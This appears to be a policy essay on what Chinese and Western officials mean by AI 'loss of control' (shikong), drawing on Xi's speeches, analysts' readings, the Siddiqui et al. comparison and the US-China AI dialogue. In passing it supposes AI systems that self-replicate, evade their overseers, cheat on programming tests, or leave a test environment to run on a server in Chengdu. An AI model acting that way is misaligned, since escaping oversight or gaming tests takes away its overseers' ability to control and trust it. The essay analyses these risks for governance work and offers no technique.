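Arcesati's reading in the DigiChina forum is the closest to Xi's wording. She writes that shikong is "probably best understood as the risk of AI systems running afoul", an English phrase almost as vague as the Chinese. She calls the July speech Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, and distinguishes it from the January speech, which was about future technologies in general. The text supports both points, since the July sentence begins with AI and the January list doesn't.

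She also doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment as international safety researchers understand it. Nothing in the speech concerns systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Xi did ask people to "shape the values of AI with humanity's common values", which sounds like value alignment, but the line comes under his third point, on mutual learning between civilisations, and continues with tolerance and cultural exchange. A developer could follow this advice by training a chatbot to respect every religion, and the same model might still cheat on its programming tests.

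Arcesati hesitates somewhat over the word "inherent". If Xi distinguishes between risks that come from inside AI and risks that follow from it, he may be worried about flaws in how developers design models. That inference is fair, but it mainly supports the malfunction sense of "loss of control". Jia and colleagues used the same word, *neisheng*, for language models' invented facts and bias. The word could also cover misaligned goals, along with any ordinary defect.

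Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pays more attention to where Xi put his remarks about risk. She writes in the same forum that leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it briefly alongside other subjects, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place and called for early warning. She sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". In her view, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but now that the models are near the frontier, China needs to address international concerns to be credible as a leader.

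The order of points in the speeches partly supports Lu. Safety was the second of Xi's four points in Shanghai, after coming last of five in January. But the Shanghai meeting was about AI governance, so any speaker would probably have raised safety early. At the science conference, which Lu also cites, ethics and safety came last of six. The call for early warning is even weaker evidence, because Xi had already made it in nearly the same words in April 2025. The clearest change between April 2025 and July 2026 was Xi's public use of shikong, which Lu doesn't discuss.

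Lu's explanation also suggests that Chinese leaders' reasons for using a term may be separate from what they mean by it. If they talk about safety partly to win over foreign governments and customers, they have a reason to choose words that foreigners recognise, such as "loss of control", which Xi used before an international audience. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic and whether action will follow, and notes that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

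Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China infers from Xi's call for laws, monitoring and emergency response that China will tighten its rules, most likely through more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. Her forecast doesn't depend on what shikong means, because regulators could introduce the same tests to look for self-replication, bomb recipes or banned political content.

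Xi's wording supports Schaefer's forecast less than it first appears to. He addressed his four points to all countries, so his call for laws was not an instruction to Chinese regulators alone. He said China was already improving its laws and rules. He didn't mention testing before release. However, Chinese officials do take direction from such speeches. In August, Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to Prothom Alo. That is consistent with her forecast, though research into a law can take years.

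The most hopeful reading comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements to show that Chinese leaders want to coordinate on the problem. It begins by stating that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control", then quotes his sentence about loss of control but omits the middle.

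The cut does no harm. Removing the demands about direction and regulation connects AI's speed directly to loss of control, as the Chinese does and the official English doesn't. But MIRI's introduction to the quotation goes further than Xi did. He asked for better measures against shikong, which implies that he thinks it could happen, but he didn't say that AI could escape. The Indian newspaper interpreted him the same way, though readers of MIRI's memo can at least check the interpretation against the quotation below it.

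Other items in the memo are more explicit than anything Xi said. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that the world must keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The heading "loss of control" could cover both Zhang's concern about losing the ability to stop the technology and Ding's concern about a race between states.

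MIRI also includes Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. That agreement is about keeping people in charge of a weapon, which a government can do by leaving AI out of the launch decision. A government can't use the same method to deal with an AI that has copied itself across the internet.

The memo's claim that Xi is willing to cooperate is better supported. He called for a global framework based on consensus and said that AI development should be a symphony rather than one country's solo. The cooperation he described included 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 of them, but he didn't propose slowing AI development. He also demanded that countries not stretch the idea of national security in AI or put their own security above that of others. MIRI's quotation ends just before this demand.

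### After July

Xi is not known to have used shikong again, but China's foreign ministry nearly repeated the Shanghai sentence. On 15 September, reporters asked its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about warnings from the American AI industry. One Anthropic scientist had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reports that Guo replied that AI's speed made it "all the more important" to develop it for good, to calibrate regulation and to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control".

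This English version keeps the link with speed and the word "promptly", both of which the translators of Xi's speech had lost. It also supplies the missing object, "it", which refers to AI. In English, "prevent from getting out of control" needs an object, whereas "forestall loss of control" doesn't, so the "it" may reflect English grammar more than what Guo had in mind.

The occasion is better evidence, because Guo used Xi's wording to answer a question about scientists who fear human extinction, so the ministry evidently thinks it suits that subject. Guo said that no single country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should play the main role. But he didn't comment on the scientists' estimates or describe how control might fail, and his answer would have fit a question about unreliable chatbots equally well.

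Xi returned to more general language in Shenzhen in November. His speech to business leaders, *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific* (Xi, 2026), mentioned faster breakthroughs in emerging technologies among the forces changing the world. AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* highlighted a passage on AI about partnerships and economic growth. When Xi met Trump, he again asked that AI remain under human control, a request Trump could accept without agreeing on what might go wrong.

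## How Western readers overstate or understate agreement

People who read in English about exchanges like the one in Shenzhen can easily overstate agreement by concluding that China and the West fear the same event and could soon deal with it together. They can also understate it by concluding that Chinese officials are really talking about the Party's hold on power, so the shared words are worthless. Both conclusions are too strong, but the arguments for them contain enough truth to persuade well-informed people.

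### The argument for broad agreement

The optimist's argument has three premises:

1. Chinese officials and Western safety researchers both warn of "loss of control".
2. The phrase refers to the same hazard in both cases.
3. People who fear the same hazard have an interest in the same measures against it.

Chinese officials may use the phrase "loss of control" less often than English readers think, because translators and journalists supply it. An Indian newspaper, for example, credited Xi with a warning about AI evading oversight that his July speech doesn't contain. But that speech does use *shikong* about AI, as do many other Chinese texts, including Framework 2.0. At a 2023 summit in Britain, China and the United States also both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that misuse or loss of control could cause catastrophic harm, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China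 Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

It is harder to show that the phrase refers to the same hazard. Framework 2.0 also uses *shikong* for the spread of weapons knowledge, and Li's definition covers ordinary faults. Some Chinese writers do clearly mean escape. Zhang and colleagues, four of whom work at Chinese universities, describe a loss-of-control event as one where an AI evades its creators' control and gathers resources so that it can copy itself and amass power. An engineer in San Francisco would accept that description, but it is weak evidence of what a vice-minister means by the same word in a speech. A Chinese reader could make a similar mistake about Americans, since the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition covers a system that merely behaves contrary to its programming.

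Even governments that fear the same hazard may want different measures, because they can disagree about whose AI is dangerous. In November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China has little reason to support that measure. The same week, when reporters asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that nobody should form closed, exclusive "small circles" (小圈子) in this field, Yicai reports.

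The best reply is that, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety during the Cold War to prevent unintended detonations, although they remained rivals. An accidental explosion would have helped neither of them. The comparison supports measures that would put neither country at much of a disadvantage, such as warning each other of incidents. It gives less support to limits on AI development, because a country that slowed down might lose its lead.

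Two governments can also agree on the name of a measure and do different things. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to register models that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and to pass a security assessment before release. The requirements Zhang and colleagues list include upholding core socialist values, avoiding discrimination and being adequately reliable. President Biden's executive order of the same year called for tests of whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. If the two countries had promised to "test models before release", both could have kept the promise without changing their policies.

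The argument fails at different points for different kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Where the argument for broad agreement fails |
|---|---|
| Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists | Mostly holds, but the signatories cannot impose the measures |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's framework | Mostly holds, but companies can ignore it |
| Escape scenario in the official frameworks | The hazard is much the same, but the measures are voluntary |
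| Weapons passage in Framework 2.0 | The hazard is proliferation, which needs different measures |
| Xi's speeches | The wording leaves the hazard open |
| Binding rules on generative AI | The rules mainly address content and security, so neither the hazard nor the tests match |

### The argument that there is nothing to agree on

The pessimist also has three claims, each meant to follow from the one before:

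1. The Party's ruling concern is political control.
2. So when its officials say *shikong*, they mean losing political control.
3. So the West has nothing to agree on with them.

Pessimists are probably right that the Party's main concern is political control. The registration rule supports this, since it applies to models that could influence public opinion. One could object that the Party has other concerns too, since an emergency planner who lists AI beside earthquakes is presumably worried about more than rumours. Pessimists can accept this and still say that political control takes priority whenever it conflicts with those other concerns.

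The meaning of *shikong* doesn't follow from this concern. A mayor who warns that a dam is about to burst may care only about re-election, but she is still talking about the dam. Her motive explains why she speaks, and perhaps when, but it doesn't change what would have to happen for her warning to come true. Similarly, if an official says that an AI agent has gone *shikong* and attacked a server, we can check the claim by examining the agent and the server, whatever the official hopes to gain.

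The pessimist can reply that motive is sometimes good evidence of meaning, and it is when a text is vague. If a mayor says only that "disaster is coming", her listeners may reasonably guess that she means the election. Xi's phrase about guarding against *shikong* is similarly vague, so it is fair to consider what the Party usually worries about. But the words around the phrase are better evidence, and in his speech they concern the speed of AI development. A reader who lets motive override explicit text could never conclude that a Chinese official was warning about a runaway machine, however clearly the official said so.

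Political priorities affect how officials classify a danger, which can make a shared fear look like censorship. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology that tested models on hazardous chemicals. The academy put this test under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A Western reader who saw only that heading would probably dismiss the test, although a chatbot that explains how to make poison gas is equally dangerous under any heading.

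The heading still affects how a model is assessed. A content test checks whether the model says something forbidden. Under the Biden order, the question was how much more the model helps a would-be attacker than an internet search would. A model that recites a warning label could fail the content test but pass the other, while one that corrects a chemist's mistakes without naming anything forbidden might pass the content test but fail the other.

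Governments that mean different things by "loss of control" can still support the same measure, such as a reliable way to shut down an agent, for different reasons. Pessimism about agreement is more justified for measures that also serve censorship. If Beijing proposed a joint standard for "controllable" output, a Western government could end up endorsing filters for political speech. That risk is a reason to read proposed standards closely, but it doesn't apply to a test of whether a model can replicate itself, because the result doesn't depend on what the model says about politics.

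### Meaning something and acting on it

Both arguments also blur the difference between what a statement means and whether the speaker will act on it. A smoker who says that smoking causes cancer means the same thing as his doctor, and may believe it, but he keeps smoking.

A Western specialist would recognise the escape scenario in the Chinese frameworks, but the frameworks don't oblige any company to prepare for it. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues argue that China's existing requirements for assessment before release, continuous monitoring and quick response could also help against graver threats, although they mainly address content and security. On their account, a rule that doesn't mention AI escape might do more to prevent it than a document that describes it vividly, but regulators would first have to change what the assessments check for.

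Doubting that Chinese officials are sincere can even make it clearer what they mean by "loss of control." In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu mentions one foreign audience that Chinese leaders now have reason to address: the more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state who signed a Call for AI Red Lines in 2025. If Lu is right, a cynical official has every reason to use the term as those signatories do, so that they feel understood. A sincere official talking to colleagues in Beijing can use the term more loosely. So a critic who says that Chinese warnings are only for show has no reason to add that they secretly mean something else.

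Better evidence of sincerity comes from what a government pays for or gives up. Arcesati says in the same forum that it will be important to watch whether signals like Xi's speech lead to faster technical safety research or to a tighter grip on the industry. Neither outcome would show what Xi meant by *shikong* in July. But funding for research on why agents evade their overseers would suggest that officials take escape seriously, while another round of content audits would suggest that their approach had not changed.

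Before the September summit, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He was partly right, since Beijing had rejected calls to slow down. But Xi had asked for changes, including new laws, monitoring and emergency response. Readers who doubt that Xi's words will guide policy should be just as cautious about Trump's later statements in favour of limits.

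### How researchers have measured agreement

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison so far. They read 30 Chinese documents and 14 American ones, including regulations, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They marked each passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, which gave them 241 Chinese and 189 American quotations. They graded the overlap on each topic as strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if it agreed in part with important differences, and weak if the two countries mostly saw the issue differently.

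They found strong overlap on two risks: users knowing too little about a system, and poor reliability, which they define as a system's inability to perform as required. Overlap was moderate on five other risks, including bias and poor cybersecurity, and weak only on privacy. They found less agreement on how to govern AI. Both countries wanted AI to help with safety work and wanted to consult many groups, but overlap was weak on liability, disclosure of information and restrictions on data or computing power.

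Siddiqui and colleagues place the escape sense of "loss of control" under "dangerous capabilities", together with weapons, cyberattacks and persuasion, rather than giving the term its own category. They grade agreement on dangerous capabilities as moderate, but most of the common ground concerns chemical and biological weapons. On model autonomy, self-replication and evasion of human control, they found "some evidence" of Chinese concern and far more discussion in the United States. They found strong agreement on reliability, but that is much closer to the malfunction sense. A reader who takes the paper's encouraging overall result as evidence of a shared fear of AI escape is therefore mostly wrong.

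Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, five months before Framework 1.0 described AI copying itself and competing with humans for control, so their study probably understates Chinese official concern today. It may overstate American concern, because 161 of the 189 American quotations come from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order, which Trump has since rescinded. The study itself cites Vice President JD Vance's remark that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

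The comparison deals with some of the problems of translation. Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents in the original and sorted passages by hazard instead of counting a phrase, so a translator's choice of "loss of control" couldn't create agreement by itself. They also left out international declarations to compare what each country tells its own people. The reference list gives several important Chinese texts in English translation, including the algorithm rules and an early safety standard, though this may only be for readers' convenience.

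The categories come from an American scheme written in English, which creates a subtler translation problem. A coder who finds *shikong* used without explanation has to decide whether it belongs under poor reliability or dangerous capabilities, and so has to settle the question at issue. Two authors independently graded each case of overlap and discussed their disagreements, and an editor checked samples of the coding. But they didn't calculate how often two people coded the same passage the same way, so an outsider can't tell how hard these decisions were.

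Wasil and Durgin collected statements by leaders in the two countries. Such a collection can show that someone important has voiced a fear, but not how common the fear is, because it leaves out speeches that don't mention it. Collecting quotations in English also doesn't control for translation. "Uncontrolled risks", the official English for one use of *shikong* in Framework 2.0, might not turn up in a search for "loss of control". A study could control for translation by having one team code the Chinese texts and another the official English versions, each recording what is out of control, and then counting the disagreements.

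Agreement has also become harder to measure because Chinese media now relay so much Western safety writing. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) studied 61 mainland sources on four Western essays about very advanced AI. He estimates that Chinese articles about *AI 2027* had more than a million readers in total, as did those about *The Adolescence of Technology* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to people in a car discussing where to eat, seconds before the car goes out of control.

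Duff calls the coverage serious and sympathetic, and 85% of the sources took no position on what they summarised. The coverage is good evidence that the ideas circulate, but a neutral summary doesn't show that its writer agrees with them, let alone its readers. The only state-affiliated sources were one state media outlet and one state-backed think tank.

The Chinese versions also differed somewhat from the original essays. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. A financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat, and a headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Duff thinks editors made most of these cuts without state instructions. An American diplomat who hears a Chinese counterpart praise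 the essay might assume that she read the paragraph about the Party and was willing to overlook it, when the version she read didn't include it.

This kind of borrowing can produce a common vocabulary before it produces agreement. A Chinese engineer who learns *shikong* from a summary of Amodei will probably mean the same thing by it as Amodei does, but she may still think the danger is remote or trust the state to handle it. Duff expects dialogues between the two countries to move faster because nobody will need to explain the basic ideas. They may, but people also discover that they disagree by explaining those ideas slowly.

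### Seven questions for any statement

A reader who meets "loss of control" or "human control" in a statement about AI can ask:

- Who would lose control?
- What would they lose control of?
- Which other risks does the statement list beside it?
- What remedy does it propose?
- Who is speaking?
- Who is the audience?
- What does the original wording say?

The AI dialogue that the US and Chinese governments announced after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 is a good test. The White House published its account on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which are nearly identical in wording. Each government promises a dialogue on "risks and benefits", another exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

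Neither passage mentions control, so a journalist who wrote that the two countries had agreed to cooperate against loss of control would be adding a hazard that neither government named. Xi did speak of control during the visit, when Mint reports him saying that the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". Control over the development of AI could include control over the pace of the whole industry as well as the behaviour of any one system.

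The passages list no risks either, so readers have to look at how each side explained the dialogue afterwards. In a commentary on 1 October, China Economic Net listed false information, leaks of personal data, algorithmic discrimination and malicious misuse. It called for the dialogue to cover the limits of AI's use, safe and controllable systems, and sudden hazards. It also said that people should control AI and AI should serve them (受控于人、服务于人), but didn't use the word *shikong*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

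The Chinese list begins with harms that China's content and data rules already address, while Bessent concentrated on the most advanced models. But a website's commentary has much less authority than a treasury secretary's speech, and it would be unfair to treat the commentary as Beijing's negotiating position.

The remedy is modest, consisting of talks and a way to pass on warnings. The word "next" in both texts implies that an exchange had already taken place. That exchange was probably the discussions, held during trade consultations, that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September. If so, AI reached the agenda through economic officials, who may care more about chips and tariffs than about how an AI system might evade human oversight.

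The speakers have the highest authority on both sides, so their words are general, as in Chinese leaders' speeches. They were also speaking to audiences at home. A dialogue about "benefits" as well as risks suited Trump, who had been telling American companies not to slow down. It also suited a Chinese government that wants to present itself as a responsible AI power without restraining its own companies.

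### The disputed name

The original wording matters most for the dialogue's name. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence". The State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name for AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry answered that it "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the US side's wording". A government can respect another's wording without adopting it, and the Chinese text kept "AI" throughout. Xi may have been polite about the term in private, but the published record doesn't support the claim that China agreed to use it.

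The name can mislead specialists, because safety researchers use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than any human. A specialist who sees "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" could think that two governments had prepared for such a machine going out of control, but in Trump's usage an "SI incident" could involve a faulty chatbot. The Chinese translation of the name would cause the same trouble, since Chinese newspapers translate Trump's term as *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), which the Fudan philosophers use in the specialists' sense. The American text can lead readers to overstate agreement, which they could avoid by checking the Chinese text.

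### After September

By mid-November the governments had told the public little about how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that they hadn't publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting of the dialogue since then, although Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November.

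Two English reports of that meeting, both based on the state news agency Xinhua, differ on what Xi wanted to prevent. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) refers to "safety risks of artificial intelligence", while Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI in Military Situations* (2026) refers to "security risks associated with AI". Both phrases almost certainly translate *anquan fengxian* (安全风险), so the difference probably comes from the translators rather than from Xi.

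Bessent gave yet another account, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Xinhua passages these outlets quote concern human control of AI in general and don't mention the armed forces. Perhaps the leaders discussed both subjects and each government publicised the one it preferred, or perhaps Xi made his usual request about human control and the Americans took it as a promise about weapons. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right, and VOA notes that the military agreement wasn't in any written statement.

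Trump gave a third version, telling NBC that he and Xi both thought at least some minimal limits would be good. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*).

### Does vagueness help?

There is a respectable case for postponing definitions, even if Trump's answer may sound careless. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argues that countries compete over how to define AI risk because each definition favours somebody. In Dong's view, American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models makes American companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it, while China's phrase "AI safety is a global public good" challenges Western dominance. If so, negotiators who insisted on a definition first would end up fighting over status. Dong,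 whose article Tsinghua CISS republished, thinks a single framework for AI risk is "neither achievable nor necessary".

The dispute over the dialogue's name supports this view. If either government had refused to go ahead until the other accepted its term, the dialogue might not have happened. Instead, each published its own version. Vague words also let leaders make promises without provoking opponents at home, and once officials meet regularly, they may find it easier to discuss a sensitive incident. In the DigiChina forum, Lu describes safety as a rare subject on which the two countries' interests may be starting to align. Demanding precise language could waste that opportunity.

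The argument against vagueness is that it only postpones the disagreement until the two sides have to decide something. Suppose an agent at a Californian company leaves its test environment and spends a day on a university server in Chengdu before engineers stop it. In the same week, somebody uses an American video model to fake a Chinese bank's chairman announcing that the bank has run out of money, and depositors start queuing. Officials in Beijing might think the video was obviously the incident to call about. The American who answered might take the call as a request for help with censorship, and might not have thought to report the agent because nobody was hurt. Both sides would trust the channel less afterwards, even though they had used it in good faith.

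This would defeat one of the dialogue's aims, which Bessent said was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The military understanding has a similar weakness. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work, and much depends on what counts as a "major" action and as human involvement. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved without exercising much judgement.

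Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said that there were too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or worsen a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price".

Vagueness seems to help most in starting talks and to do the most harm once somebody has to act on a promise. Dong's argument doesn't really support vagueness at that later stage, because countries can manage their different ideas of risk only if they know what those ideas are.

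Officials could also avoid the argument over definitions by agreeing on a list of events that require a call. The list might include a model leaving its test environment and reaching a computer its developer doesn't own. An American official could call this loss of control and a Chinese official could call it *shikong* or merely a fault, but both would know that it required a call. It would be harder to get either government to report one of its own companies.
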